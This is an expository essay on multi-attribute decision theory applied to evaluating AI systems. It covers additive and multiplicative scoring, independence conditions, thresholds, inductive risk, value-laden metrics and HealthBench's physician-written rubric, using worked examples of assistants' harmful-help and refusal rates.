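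In the running example, Assistant A fulfills 2 percent of harmful requests and refuses 16 percent of legitimate ones, while Assistant B fulfills 6 percent and refuses 4 percent. Suppose a user thinks one harmful answer is as bad as losing two good answers to legitimate questions. Per 100 requests of each kind, A gives four fewer harmful answers, which she considers worth eight good answers. If every answer is correct, A's twelve extra refusals lose twelve good answers, so she prefers B. If half of all answers are wrong, wrong answers are merely useless, and harmful answers do the same damage as before, those refusals lose only six good answers, so she prefers A. She always wants fewer harmful answers, fewer refusals and fewer errors, but her tradeoff between the first two depends on the third.

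In the running example, though, the error rate ranges only from zero to 10 percent. Over that range the twelve refusals lose between 10.8 and 12 good answers, and she prefers B throughout. Keeney (1975) writes in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that where the conditions don't hold exactly, it may be a good approximation to assume that they do, or an analyst can use different formulas in different regions. An evaluator who compares only assistants with over 85 percent accuracy could treat persuasiveness as a good thing with little error.

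### The additivity theorem

If there are at least three attributes, mutual preferential independence is nearly all that an additive ranking needs. Bouyssou and Pirlot state the theorem with its technical conditions:

- The person can compare any two systems, and their preferences never run in a circle.
- At least three of the attributes make a difference to them.
- If changing one attribute can make a system better than some reference system or worse than it, a level in between makes the two equally good. (This is "restricted solvability".)
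- No difference on an attribute is so large that a person could never cover it in equal steps. (This is the "Archimedean" condition.)

Under these conditions, an additive model reproduces the person's ranking if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Once an analyst has fixed the two ends of each attribute's range at 0 and 1, only one set of value functions and weights reproduces that ranking.

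The proof constructs each value function by taking a small improvement in one attribute as a unit and counting improvements in another attribute that the person finds equally good. Suppose the unit is a cut in harmful help from 10 to 9 percent. The person might find a cut in refusals from 20 to 18 percent exactly as good as that unit, and the same might be true of the next cut, from 18 to 15 percent. Each of these cuts is worth one unit, so counting them produces the value function for refusals. The analyst can then use a refusal cut as the unit for measuring harmful help. The person never has to say how important anything is. Independence matters because it keeps the unit the same size when the other attributes change.

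With only two attributes, preferential independence demands very little. Anyone who always wants fewer harmful answers and fewer refusals satisfies it, including people whose tradeoffs no sum can reproduce. They also need to satisfy the Thomsen condition, which concerns whether their tradeoffs fit together. Suppose a person is indifferent between these pairs of assistants:

- 4 percent harmful help with 10 percent refusals, and 6 percent with 5 percent
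- 6 percent harmful help with 15 percent refusals, and 8 percent with 10 percent

In the first pair, a rise in harmful help from 4 to 6 percent offsets a cut in refusals from 10 to 5 percent. In the second, a rise from 6 to 8 percent offsets a cut from 15 to 10. An additive model sums these trade-offs, so the person must also be indifferent between 4 percent harmful help with 15 percent refusals and 8 percent harmful help with 5 percent refusals. If they aren't, no choice of curves and weights will fit their preferences.

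Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, presents a closely related requirement, the Reidemeister condition, and describes a house buyer who might violate it. If the house is cheap, he can use extra space for parties. If it is expensive, he has no money left for parties and the extra space is just more to clean. Awarding points for floor space without looking at the price would make no sense.

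The theorem assumes that levels can vary smoothly, whereas an evaluation usually covers a short list of systems. Bouyssou and Pirlot show that a finite list can satisfy independence and still have no additive model. Their example ranks nine options, with three levels on each of two attributes, and the inequalities an additive model would have to satisfy contradict one another when added up. No fixed number of extra conditions is sufficient for every finite list. But an analyst with a particular list can skip the conditions, because each stated preference translates into an inequality between unknown values, and a linear program can determine whether any values satisfy them all. In a method called UTA, the decision-maker ranks a few options they know well, and a linear program searches for value functions that reproduce the ranking.

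### Strength of preference

Smith and Dyer wrote their paper as an argument between themselves, starting from a US Air Force study that scored 43 system concepts on 134 attributes and added up the results. Dyer described the study's value function as "measurable", meaning that differences between totals show how strongly someone prefers one option to another. Smith objected that the study never mentioned measurability, and that mutual preferential independence was enough for an additive model. Dyer agreed that it was enough for an additive model to exist. But the analysts had built their value functions one attribute at a time, without asking about tradeoffs, a method that requires a stronger condition.

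A weighted sum requires difference independence. An attribute satisfies this condition if a given improvement on it adds the same value whatever the levels of the other attributes. Preferential independence concerns only which of two systems is better, not how much better, so it can hold when difference independence fails.

Suppose a user cares only about how many correct answers she gets per hundred questions, which is the share of questions the assistant answers multiplied by its accuracy. Both factors range from 20 to 100 percent. Assistant E answers 60 percent of questions with 60 percent accuracy, which gives her 36 correct answers. Assistant F answers every question with 30 percent accuracy, which gives her 30, so she prefers E.

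An analyst asks her which accuracy level splits the improvement from 20 to 100 percent into two equally valuable parts. She says 60 percent, because each half adds the same number of correct answers. She gives the same answer for the share answered, so the analyst draws a straight line for each measure. Her weights are equal because, starting from the worst assistant, raising either measure from 20 to 100 percent increases her correct answers from 4 to 20. Under the additive model, E scores 0.50 and F scores 0.56, so the wrong assistant ranks first.

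She answered every question sensibly. An additive model can represent her preferences, because taking logarithms turns a product into a sum without changing the order. But its value functions are logarithmic, and the midpoint is 45 percent instead of 60. These functions give E a score of 0.68 and F a score of 0.63. The midpoint question gave the wrong value because an extra ten points of accuracy are worth more to her when the assistant answers more questions.

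Smith and Dyer give an example involving quality of life, length of life and consumption. To ask the correct question, the analyst has to find a quality level and a number of years such that the person would give up that many years to rise from the worst quality to that level, and the same number again to rise from there to perfect health. For their imaginary decision-maker, who starts with 50 years and a quality range from 0.2 to 1, the answer is a quality of 0.447 and a sacrifice of 40 years. Few people could work that out in an interview. Smith and Dyer know of only one application of the technique, and they doubt that even its subjects thought about the other attribute.

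Analysts who use midpoints or direct ratings rely on a result from Dyer and Sarin's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (1979), which gives three conditions that are together sufficient for a sum to express strength of preference. The attributes must be mutually preferentially independent, and at least one must be difference independent of the others. Preferences must also agree with judgments of improvement, so that if someone prefers x to y, they consider going from a worse option z to x a bigger improvement than going from z to y.

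Some theorists distrust the idea of strength of preference. The economist Mark Machina wrote that if someone asked him to compare the strength of two preferences, he would ask what the question meant. An observer can see which drink a person chooses but not how much they prefer it. Smith hoped to avoid the problem by asking what people would pay for each improvement. Dyer pointed out that the payments can be added up only if each stays the same regardless of how much money the person has and what else they are getting, which is difference independence again. Dyer and Morton both think people understand comparisons between improvements well enough to make them. That seems right for comparing two cuts in a refusal rate, but an evaluator who uses such comparisons should check that the answers don't depend on the rest of the system.

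### Uncertain outcomes

Evaluators often have to choose before they know how a system will perform, so they need the average value over the possible outcomes. Averaging a sum of values is justified only if preferences also satisfy additive independence, which means that a person cares only about the probability of each level on each attribute, not about which levels occur together.

A hospital might have to choose between two versions of a diagnostic model that serves two equally large groups of patients. Nobody has tested either version on the hospital's own patients. The "together" version is equally likely to have an error rate of 5 percent for both groups or 15 percent for both. The "apart" version will have an error rate of 5 percent for one group and 15 percent for the other, and each group is equally likely to get the lower rate.

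In both versions, each group has an even chance of 5 or 15 percent. If v₁ and v₂ are the weighted values for the two groups, the average total for the together version is

½[v₁(5) + v₂(5)] + ½[v₁(15) + v₂(15)]

and for the apart version it is

½[v₁(5) + v₂(15)] + ½[v₁(15) + v₂(5)]

The two expressions contain the same four terms, so an additive model gives both versions the same score for any weights and any curves. Someone who cares about equality would not rate them equally, because the apart version is certain to give one group three times the error rate of the other. Another person might prefer the apart version because it can never give every patient a 15 percent error rate. An additive model cannot represent either preference.

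Bacchus and Grove (1995), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, give an example with the same structure. A person assigns a utility of 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. An even chance of both or neither has an average utility of 2.5. If all four outcomes are equally likely, the average is 2, although the chances of health and of wealth are each still one half. This person always prefers health to sickness and wealth to poverty, so the weighted sum fails here without a reversal like the one for persuasiveness.

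The gamble alone also doesn't show why someone prefers the together version. They may dislike inequality, or they may think that two good results are worth more than twice one. It can help to ask, without any gamble, how much more they would have the hospital pay to cut the first group's error rate from 15 to 5 percent. If the second group's rate is 5 percent, the cut closes a gap, and if it is 15 percent, the cut opens one. Someone who would pay much more in the first case cares about how the groups compare. Their preferences also violate preferential independence when cost is included as a third attribute.

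### Correlation and double counting

All these conditions concern what people want, so a statistical correlation between attributes doesn't violate them. Among Assistants A, B and C, harmful help and wrongful refusals are perfectly correlated. Every two points less of harmful help come with six points more of refusals. The administrator could still hold a constant view of how many refusals one harmful answer is worth, and the weighted sum was a fair summary of her preferences. Accuracy and persuasiveness, on the other hand, might be entirely uncorrelated across a hundred assistants, and adding them would still be a mistake. (A judge's impression of one attribute may also color the score they give another, but that is an error of measurement.)

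Correlation matters when additive independence fails. The together and apart versions differ only in how the two groups' error rates are correlated. An evaluator who cares about the difference needs to estimate the probability of each combination of error rates, which takes more data than estimating each group's rate separately.

Double counting is a separate mistake, in which an evaluator lists the same consequence under two names. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, uses the example of a house buyer who cares about total cost. Maintenance is part of total cost, so the buyer shouldn't score it again. If two houses have the same total cost and differ only in maintenance, the buyer should be indifferent between them. But maintenance has a value of its own if the buyer would take pride in keeping it low and boast of it to friends.

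An evaluation of an assistant might score "fulfills harmful requests" and "breaks the developer's safety policy". If the policy forbids little except fulfilling harmful requests, the assistant loses points twice for one bad answer. A manual for British officials, *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), suggests asking "Why do you care about that?" until there is nothing more to say. People care about the number of safety features in a car because the features reduce injuries, so reducing injuries is the end and the features are a means. Features are easier to count, which is one reason means so often appear on lists of criteria.

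Swing weighting can expose double counting if the analyst explicitly asks how much it is worth to go from the worst to the best level of policy compliance while the number of harmful requests fulfilled stays the same. A stakeholder who cares about compliance only because of the harm should answer "nothing". By the same test, two correlated attributes can both deserve a weight. A bullet that wounds a suspect more severely may also be more dangerous to bystanders, but the injuries are to different people, so a city council can reasonably count both.

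### Redefining the attributes

When independence fails, the usual advice is to change the attributes. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame such failures almost entirely on badly chosen attributes. For example, a diner who wants pizza today and steak tomorrow, but not the same dish twice, values variety, which the list of meals does not include as an attribute.

This works well for persuasiveness. The evaluator can replace accuracy and persuasiveness with the two right-hand columns of the table, the numbers of readers left with true and with false beliefs. More true beliefs are always better and more false ones are always worse, so a sum is at least plausible. The weights now express how bad a false belief is relative to how good a true one is, which people can debate. If the two are equal, persuasiveness helps whenever accuracy is above 50 percent. If a false belief is three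 times as bad as a true one is good, accuracy has to be above 75 percent. However, the evaluator must find out what readers believe afterward, which is harder than rating answers for accuracy and style.

For the two groups of patients, the evaluator can use the average error rate and the gap between the groups. The together version has no gap and an average of either 5 or 15 percent, while the apart version has a gap of 10 points and an average of 10 percent. If value is linear in the average, any positive weight on the gap now favors the together version.

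But the evaluator should choose the weight on the gap carefully. Suppose two equally sized groups of patients have error rates of 5 and 15 percent, and a developer makes the model worse for the first group until both are at 15 percent. The average error rises by 5 points and the gap falls by 10. If a point of gap counts for more than half as much as a point of average error, the total improves, even though no patient is better off and half are worse off. Some egalitarians would accept that result, but many people who say they care about equality would not, so the evaluator should show them this example before settling the weight.

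The new attributes also can't vary independently. If the average error rate is 3 percent, the gap can't exceed 6 points, so nobody can sensibly compare a system with a 3 percent average and a 10-point gap. Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that their theorems apply only when every combination of levels is possible, and that results for restricted sets are hard to obtain. A 4-point gap may also matter differently between 1 and 5 percent than between 41 and 45 percent.

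An evaluator could keep redefining the attributes until a weighted sum fits any preference. In the extreme case, the only attribute is "overall goodness", which is perfectly additive but defeats the purpose of decomposition.

### Multiplicative and other formulas

The alternative is to keep the attributes and change the formula. Health economists do this with the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies length of life by a score for its quality. Morton explains that a weighted sum would be absurd here because it would award points for excellent health during a life extension of zero length.

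Keeney gives the general multiplicative form. If u₁, u₂ and so on are utilities from 0 to 1 on the separate attributes, and k₁, k₂ and so on are scaling constants, the total U satisfies

1 + KU = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Each k is the utility of a system with that attribute at its best and all the others at their worst. The k's determine the extra constant K, since U must equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. If the k's add up to 1, the formula reduces to a weighted sum. If they add up to less than 1, good results on several attributes are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

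Suppose a 5 percent error rate has a utility of 1 for either group and a 15 percent rate has a utility of 0. Someone who gives a total utility of 0.4 to a system that serves only one group well has k₁ = k₂ = 0.4 and K = 1.25. For them, the together version is worth 0.5 on average and the apart version 0.4, so they prefer the together version. Someone who gives the same system 0.6, because at least half the patients do well, has K = −0.56 and prefers the apart version by 0.6 to 0.5.

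By Keeney's count, the multiplicative form requires the same information as the additive one, n utility functions and n constants. It also requires utility independence, which means that a person's preferences among gambles on one attribute don't depend on the levels of the others. With two attributes, each must be utility independent of the other. With three or more, it is enough that one attribute is utility independent of the rest and that its tradeoff with each of the others doesn't depend on the remaining attributes. Dyer and Sarin derived a similar multiplicative form for strength of preference, although a later paper, *On the Difference Between the Cardinalities of Measurable Value Functions*, found that their theorem needs an additional technical condition.

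The multiplicative form can't represent the persuasiveness example because it assumes utility independence, which allows the other attributes to change the strength of a preference but not its direction. In this example, they reverse the preference for persuasiveness.

If each attribute is utility independent of the others but the remaining conditions fail, the formula needs a constant for every combination of best and worst levels, which means 8 constants for three attributes and 1,024 for ten. Keeney describes a study by Yntema and Klem that used the eight-constant version. Twenty Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel, then chose the safer of two landings in 40 pairs. Yntema and Klem compared these choices with those the formula implied and found the results satisfactory. So people can supply the constants for three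 attributes they know well, but could hardly do so for ten.

The Choquet integral is another way to let attributes interact. It gives a weight to every group of attributes as well as to each one alone. For two groups of patients it takes a simple form:

total = lower value + m × (higher value − lower value)

m is the weight of one group on its own. If m is 0.5, the total is the plain average. If m is 0.3, the total is the average minus a fifth of the gap, so the apart version scores 0.3 and the together version scores 0.5. Because m can't be negative, the penalty never exceeds half the gap, and making the model worse for one group never improves the total. That is an advantage over choosing the weight on the gap freely.

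The Choquet integral also needs many weights, up to 1,022 for ten attributes. It also requires determining which attribute has the lower value, which is easy for two error rates. For harmful help and wrongful refusals, someone would have to decide whether 4 percent of one is better or worse than 10 percent of the other before assigning any weights. Since the total can never fall when an attribute improves, the Choquet integral can't handle persuasiveness either.

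### Limits and strict priorities

All the formulas so far let a good result on one attribute make up, at least partly, for a bad result on another. Some people think rights and prohibitions should not be traded off this way. Bouyssou and Pirlot imagine a firm comparing an investment in software with one in the cocaine market. There may be no profit large enough to make the cocaine investment as acceptable as the software investment.

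A weighted sum can partly accommodate this. If harmful help has a weight of 0.6, an assistant at the worst end of the harmful-help range can't match the total score of one at the best end, however well it does on everything else. But a small enough difference in harmful help can always be offset by a difference in refusals.

A minimum threshold removes unacceptable systems before anyone adds up weighted scores. Under British guidance on public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, officials first discard options that fail a critical success factor, and they use weights only if no clear favorite remains. Changing the threshold by one percentage point can decide the result, as the hospital's 5 percent limit on harmful help showed.

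No finite test can show that a system meets a limit of zero. If a tester makes 300 harmful requests and the assistant fulfills none, the true rate could still be close to 1 percent. An absolute prohibition therefore has to become a limit on risk, such as 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. The people who wanted the prohibition may feel that they have lost the argument, but without such a limit no system could pass.

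Lexical priority is stricter than a threshold. The evaluator ranks systems by the most important attribute and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words. This ranking satisfies mutual preferential independence, but when the attributes vary smoothly, it fails the theorem's technical conditions because no improvement in refusals, however large, is worth as much as the smallest reduction in harmful help.

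Lexical priority gives absurd results when applied to measured rates. An assistant that fulfills 20 of 1,000 harmful requests and refuses every legitimate one would rank above an assistant that fulfills 21 harmful requests and refuses no legitimate ones. Because measured rates almost never tie, the other attributes rarely affect the ranking, which depends instead on differences that may be due to chance.

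The obvious remedy is to ignore differences in harmful help of less than, say, one percentage point. But then preferences can run in a circle:

| Assistant | Harmful requests fulfilled | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0% | 30% |
| Q | 2.8% | 20% |
| R | 3.6% | 10% |

Assistant Q beats assistant P because their harm rates count as equal and Q refuses less. R beats Q for the same reason. But P beats R, because R's harm rate is 1.6 points higher, which is too large a difference to count as equal. No set of totals can represent these results, because P's total would have to be higher than R's, R's higher than Q's, and Q's higher than P's.

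Lexical priority makes more sense for a yes-or-no attribute, such as whether a system's operator had consent to use patients' records. The Government Analysis Function also mentions outranking methods, which analysts developed for cases where a good score on one criterion shouldn't make up for a bad score on another. These methods only rank the options, so an official can't use them to compare an option's benefit with its cost.

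### Testing independence with stakeholders

In 1984 the US Department of Energy compared five possible sites for a nuclear waste repository using three simple methods. Reviewers objected that two of the methods lacked firm theoretical foundations and that the department had not applied the third properly. The department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) set out a replacement, with a separate step for verifying independence before anyone assessed weights. Analysts were to look for special cases that would contradict the assumption and accept it if they found none. One test used a gamble like the hospital's, with environmental damage and economic cost in place of the two error rates.

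Smith and Dyer recommend asking whether tradeoffs between two attributes depend on the others, and whether the size of an improvement does. For AI assistants, an evaluator might ask stakeholders these questions:

| Question | Condition | An answer that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Would you ever want this attribute to be lower, and in another case higher? | Preferential independence, one attribute | "I want an accurate assistant to persuade people and an inaccurate one not to." |
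| You are indifferent between 4% harmful help with 20% refusals and 10% harmful help with no refusals. Does that change if both assistants make errors in 10% of answers instead of none? | Preferential independence, two attributes | "Yes. Refusals matter less if the answers are often wrong." |
| Is cutting errors from 10% to 5% a bigger improvement in an assistant that refuses fewer questions? | Difference independence | "Yes, because more people read its mistakes." |
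| Do you prefer an even chance that both groups do well or both do badly, or a certainty that one does well and the other badly? | Additive independence | Any preference either way |

An evaluator can skip the last two questions if they only want to rank systems with known results and they derive the value functions from tradeoffs. The third question matters when the value functions come from midpoints or ratings, and the fourth matters when the results are uncertain.

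Ten attributes form 1,022 groups that could violate preferential independence, but evaluators don't need to check them all. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, builds on a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman. Under this theorem, if two overlapping groups of attributes are each preferentially independent of the rest, so are their union, the part they share and the parts they don't share. Checking nine pairs is therefore enough for ten attributes, such as harmful help paired with each of the other nine. Keeney proves the same result for utility independence.

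The questions work best when they compare the extremes of the range. A stakeholder who sees no difference between error rates of 3 and 5 percent may see one between zero and 10, and if the tradeoff stays the same across the widest change, it will probably stay the same across smaller ones. Stakeholders may also give different answers, because independence depends on a person's preferences, not on the assistant. If only one member of a panel rejects the hospital's gamble, the evaluator can still use average error and the gap for everyone, and members who don't care about the gap can give it a weight of zero.

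## Whether performance can be scored without value judgments

Before a tester can report that an assistant refuses 16 percent of legitimate requests, somebody has to decide which requests are legitimate, and that depends partly on what they think is good or bad. The additive model and its alternatives all start from performance scores like this one. The examples so far have treated those scores as plain facts, and Adelman's division of labor between experts and policy makers relies on the same assumption.

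### Choices that come before the test

Suppose each rate for Assistants A and B in the running example comes from 100 requests. Ten of the legitimate requests are about lethal doses and don't say who is asking. A refused all ten and B answered them all. A second tester thinks these ten belong with the harmful requests and moves them.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled, first tester | 2 of 100 (2%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
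| Legitimate requests refused, first tester | 16 of 100 (16%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Harmful requests fulfilled, second tester | 2 of 110 (1.8%) | 16 of 110 (14.5%) |
| Legitimate requests refused, second tester | 6 of 90 (6.7%) | 4 of 90 (4.4%) |

Neither assistant's behavior changed, but the administrator's colleague, who preferred B, would now prefer A by a wide margin if he weighed harmful answers against refusals as he did before. The second tester has not made a factual mistake either. Whether a stranger's question about lethal doses is legitimate depends on how much one cares about the many people who ask it innocently and the few who might use the answer.

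Fairness scores depend just as much on definitions. Suppose 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women who apply to a bank would repay a loan. The bank's model approves 90 percent of the people who would repay and 10 percent of those who wouldn't, so it approves 74 men and 50 women. The gap between men and women is 24 percentage points under demographic parity, which compares overall approval rates, and zero under equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay.

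In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) had people without AI training choose among definitions of fairness. The participants examined a model that used 20 facts about each loan applicant to classify them as a good or bad credit risk. They picked the facts on which the model should not discriminate, paired each with one of eight standard metrics or a metric of their own, and set the largest deviation they would accept. The 26 people in the analysis produced 128 pairs. Of these, 31 used counterfactual fairness, which requires the result to stay the same when only that one fact about an applicant changes. Another 28 used custom metrics, most of which combined standard ones. Nobody chose demographic parity, one of the metrics experts use most.

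The participants also considered more attributes than experts who work with this dataset, who tend to check age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. Fifteen of the 26 also wanted protection for people who had not registered a telephone. The participants set stricter limits too. Those who applied counterfactual fairness to age would accept a deviation of 6 percent on average, while experts often allow 10 or 20. A model with a deviation of 8 percent would fail under the participants' average limit but pass under the limits experts often use.

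The participants were mostly young, and the researchers had openly offered them the custom option, so the counts are a poor guide to borrowers in general. In a follow-up, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 lay participants wrote 47 criteria, 32 of which went beyond any single existing metric. Two participants combined demographic parity with counterfactual fairness, so the zero in the earlier study is weak evidence that people reject it.

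The researchers in the earlier study recruited 30 people but excluded four, leaving 26, because those four judged fairness by which information a model should use, such as evidence of ability to repay, and not by its results. That was reasonable in a study of outcomes, but it removed one view of fairness before the counting began. The follow-up included that view, and 18 of its 47 criteria concerned how the model used information.

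Choosing equal opportunity over demographic parity takes a value judgment. Once people have chosen a definition, though, anyone can calculate the gap and get the same answer without making another value judgment.

In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) think evaluators mostly list the wrong attributes and should measure how an AI system changes what its users can do, rather than the quality of its output. One of the paper's examples is a widely used sepsis prediction model that did well in internal validation but, in use, missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 percent of patients.

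The measure is the user's capability after using the system minus their capability before, with a choice of two baselines. Suppose an engineer solves 60 of 100 test problems before her company buys a coding assistant. A year later she solves 85 with it and 55 without it. The assistant adds 30 problems to what she can now solve unaided, but her unaided score is 5 lower than it was a year ago. Both numbers are correct, and an employer and an engineer worried about her next job might well disagree about which to report.

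Mondal and Bhardwaj keep the results for different abilities and users separate and treat any weighted total as a later reporting step, because "aggregation is itself a form of concealment". Their proposal therefore keeps scores apart from weights. The scores still depend on values, since somebody has to choose the abilities, users and length of time, but those choices concern things that people care about directly.

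Sampling can also introduce weights that nobody chose. Suppose an assistant fulfills 2 percent of harmful requests in English and 12 percent in Swahili. A test with nine English requests for every Swahili one gives an overall rate of 3 percent, and a test with equal numbers gives 7 percent. The proportions may reflect only which requests were easy to collect. If the tester reports the rate for each language, the people responsible for weighting the results can choose the weights themselves.

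### How much evidence is enough

Even with settled definitions, a tester has to decide when the evidence justifies a finding. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision requires a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough to accept one, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call the risk of such mistakes inductive risk.

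At 95 percent confidence, as in the earlier example, a tester needs the system to handle 299 harmful requests without a failure to show that its true failure rate is below 1 percent. At 99 percent, she needs 459. Both numbers can be calculated, but the calculation doesn't determine which confidence level a hospital should adopt.

The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, finds the same problem in what looks like raw data. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave three groups of rats different doses of dioxin for two years, kept a fourth as a control, and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Over the next 14 years, three different teams re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer the rats had. Calling doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer and risks weak regulation, while calling them cancerous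 risks needless regulation. Deciding which mistake to avoid more carefully means weighing people's health against economic costs.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. One finding may also inform many decisions, and an error may do more harm in some than in others, so no single standard of proof could suit them all.

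Jeffrey's advice makes a real difference to an AI evaluator. Suppose a grader reads an assistant's answers to 100 harmful requests. Eighty are clearly harmless, and she thinks each of the other 20 has a 30 percent chance of giving someone real help. If she has to mark every answer harmful or harmless, she needs a cutoff. Let M be the cost of missing a harmful answer and F the cost of a false alarm. If p is the probability that an answer is harmful, marking it harmful is the better bet when

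pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50 percent and she records no harmful answers. If missing a harmful answer is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, the cutoff is 10 percent and she records 20. If she reports probabilities instead, the expected number of harmful answers is 20 × 0.3 = 6, however bad each mistake is.

Of these three results, a weighted sum should use the 6 percent. The weights already account for how bad harmful help is, so a grader who lowers her cutoff because harmful help is bad counts that concern twice. The administrator thinks one harmful answer is as bad as about 3.3 wrongful refusals. If the grader recorded 20 harmful answers, the administrator would penalize the assistant as heavily as for 67 wrongful refusals, when the expected harm justifies a penalty equal to only 20 refusals.

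Rudner had foreseen Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent has accepted the claim that the probability is 30 percent, and must have judged the evidence for that claim good enough. Douglas agrees that reporting uncertainty only moves the value judgment to an earlier step, where it is harder to see. She adds that scientists cannot always report the uncertainty. Epidemiologists rely on death certificates, which are sometimes wrong, and for rare diseases nobody knows how often, so they cannot include the error rate in their results.

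The regress is a less serious problem than it seems. A grader can be 30 percent confident that each of 20 answers is useful without first accepting a separate claim about her confidence, and specialists can check her estimates by trying the answers. If about six prove useful, her estimates were sound, whatever she thinks of the consequences. The practical difficulty is more serious. A tester has to decide how many ways to rephrase a refused request before concluding that the assistant won't help, and nobody knows how much harmful help another week of trying would have produced.

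An evaluator can therefore follow Jeffrey when grading individual answers, but not when deciding whether to stop testing or declare a system safe. For those decisions, she should say which mistake she tried harder to avoid. Douglas argues in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* that experts should use values only to judge how much an uncertainty matters. By that standard, an evaluator may run 160 more tests because wrongly declaring a system safe could kill someone, but she may not overlook a failure because she expects the product to do good.

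### Words that describe and judge at once

Some attributes are hard to define neutrally because the words for them both describe and evaluate. Calling an answer "cruel" or "manipulative" describes what it does to the reader and also condemns it. Philosophers call such terms thick, in contrast to thin terms like "good" and "wrong", which evaluate a thing but describe little about it.

Some philosophers hold that a thick term such as "cruel" is a description plus a verdict, in which case a tester can keep the description and drop the verdict. Others doubt that anyone can state the description without the verdict. Defining "cruel" as "knowingly causing distress", for example, would include a doctor who tells a patient the truth about a tumor. Adding "without good reason" excludes the doctor, but then the grader has to decide what counts as a good reason. On this view, someone who doesn't understand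 why cruelty is bad could memorize many examples of cruel answers and still misjudge the next one.

Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose metrics that contain ethical terms, such as the number of responsible decisions a system makes divided by all its decisions. This is a ratio like a refusal rate, but somebody has to judge whether each decision was responsible. Waters and her co-authors acknowledge that people may never agree on what ethical concepts like this mean. The evaluator also has to choose what counts as a decision. A neural network that rejects a loan has made one decision if she counts outputs, but many if she counts every node's activation. Waters and her co-authors therefore warn against comparing systems without a common way of counting.

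Technical terms such as "hallucination" can cause similar trouble. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of cooperating AI agents in which an LLM judge looked for hallucinations, meaning false claims. The judge counted any statement that conflicted with the facts, even when an agent was only reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring, so a better model would not have fixed it. The error was also more common in some of the compared conditions than in others, so it biased the result rather than just adding noise.

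An evaluator who wants to measure manipulation can define it as a list of behaviors a grader can observe, such as inventing a deadline or repeating an offer after the user has declined it. Different graders will produce similar counts, but an assistant may manipulate people in a way that nobody listed. Or the evaluator can show the answers to a panel of users and report, for example, that 70 out of 100 called an answer manipulative. That result is a fact about the panel's values, and it is fine to report as long as nobody presents it as a measurement of the answer alone.

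### HealthBench

HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries, combines all these difficulties in one score. It has 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each one, 48,562 in total. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for faults. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the positive points available.

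Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a question from a diabetic woman who is afraid of needles and asks what she should know before starting insulin. The table applies that example's criteria to two hypothetical responses.

| Criterion | Points | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | 5 | Met | Met |
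| Gives instructions for safety monitoring | 7 | Met | Not met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | Met | Met |
| Recommends asking a health professional about doses | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Fabricates clinical information | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 14/22 = 0.64 | 11/22 = 0.50 |

The response that makes things up scores higher than the honest but incomplete one. If the penalty for fabrication were 12 points instead of 8, the honest response would score higher, 0.50 to 0.45, with every mark unchanged. The data lists the marks and the points separately, so a hospital that disagrees with the points can change them and keep the marks.

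The marks still contain value judgments. "Overly complex" is an evaluation, and whether one sentence about thin needles "addresses" a patient's fear depends on how much the grader requires. The program also affects the weights when it divides by the available points. Six points are 27 percent of the available total in this conversation but would be 10 percent in a conversation with 60 positive points. Every conversation counts equally in the average, so the mix of topics also affects the weights. Emergency referrals make up 9.6 percent of the conversations and global health 21.9 percent, which gives global health more than twice the influence.

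Physicians who wrote responses without AI help scored 0.13, while the models of April 2025 scored 0.49. About 39 percent of the criteria concern completeness, so part of that gap may come from how much the test rewards thoroughness. A doctor might reasonably think a frightened patient needs a short answer.

OpenAI also had physicians grade responses against 34 criteria of more general importance. Each case consisted of one response and one criterion, and usually two physicians graded it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on 35 percent of cases.

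Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the met and not-met labels among its sources. The criterion accounted for 15.8 percent, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The physician accounted for only 2.4 percent, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The other 81.8 percent was case-to-case variation with no identified source.

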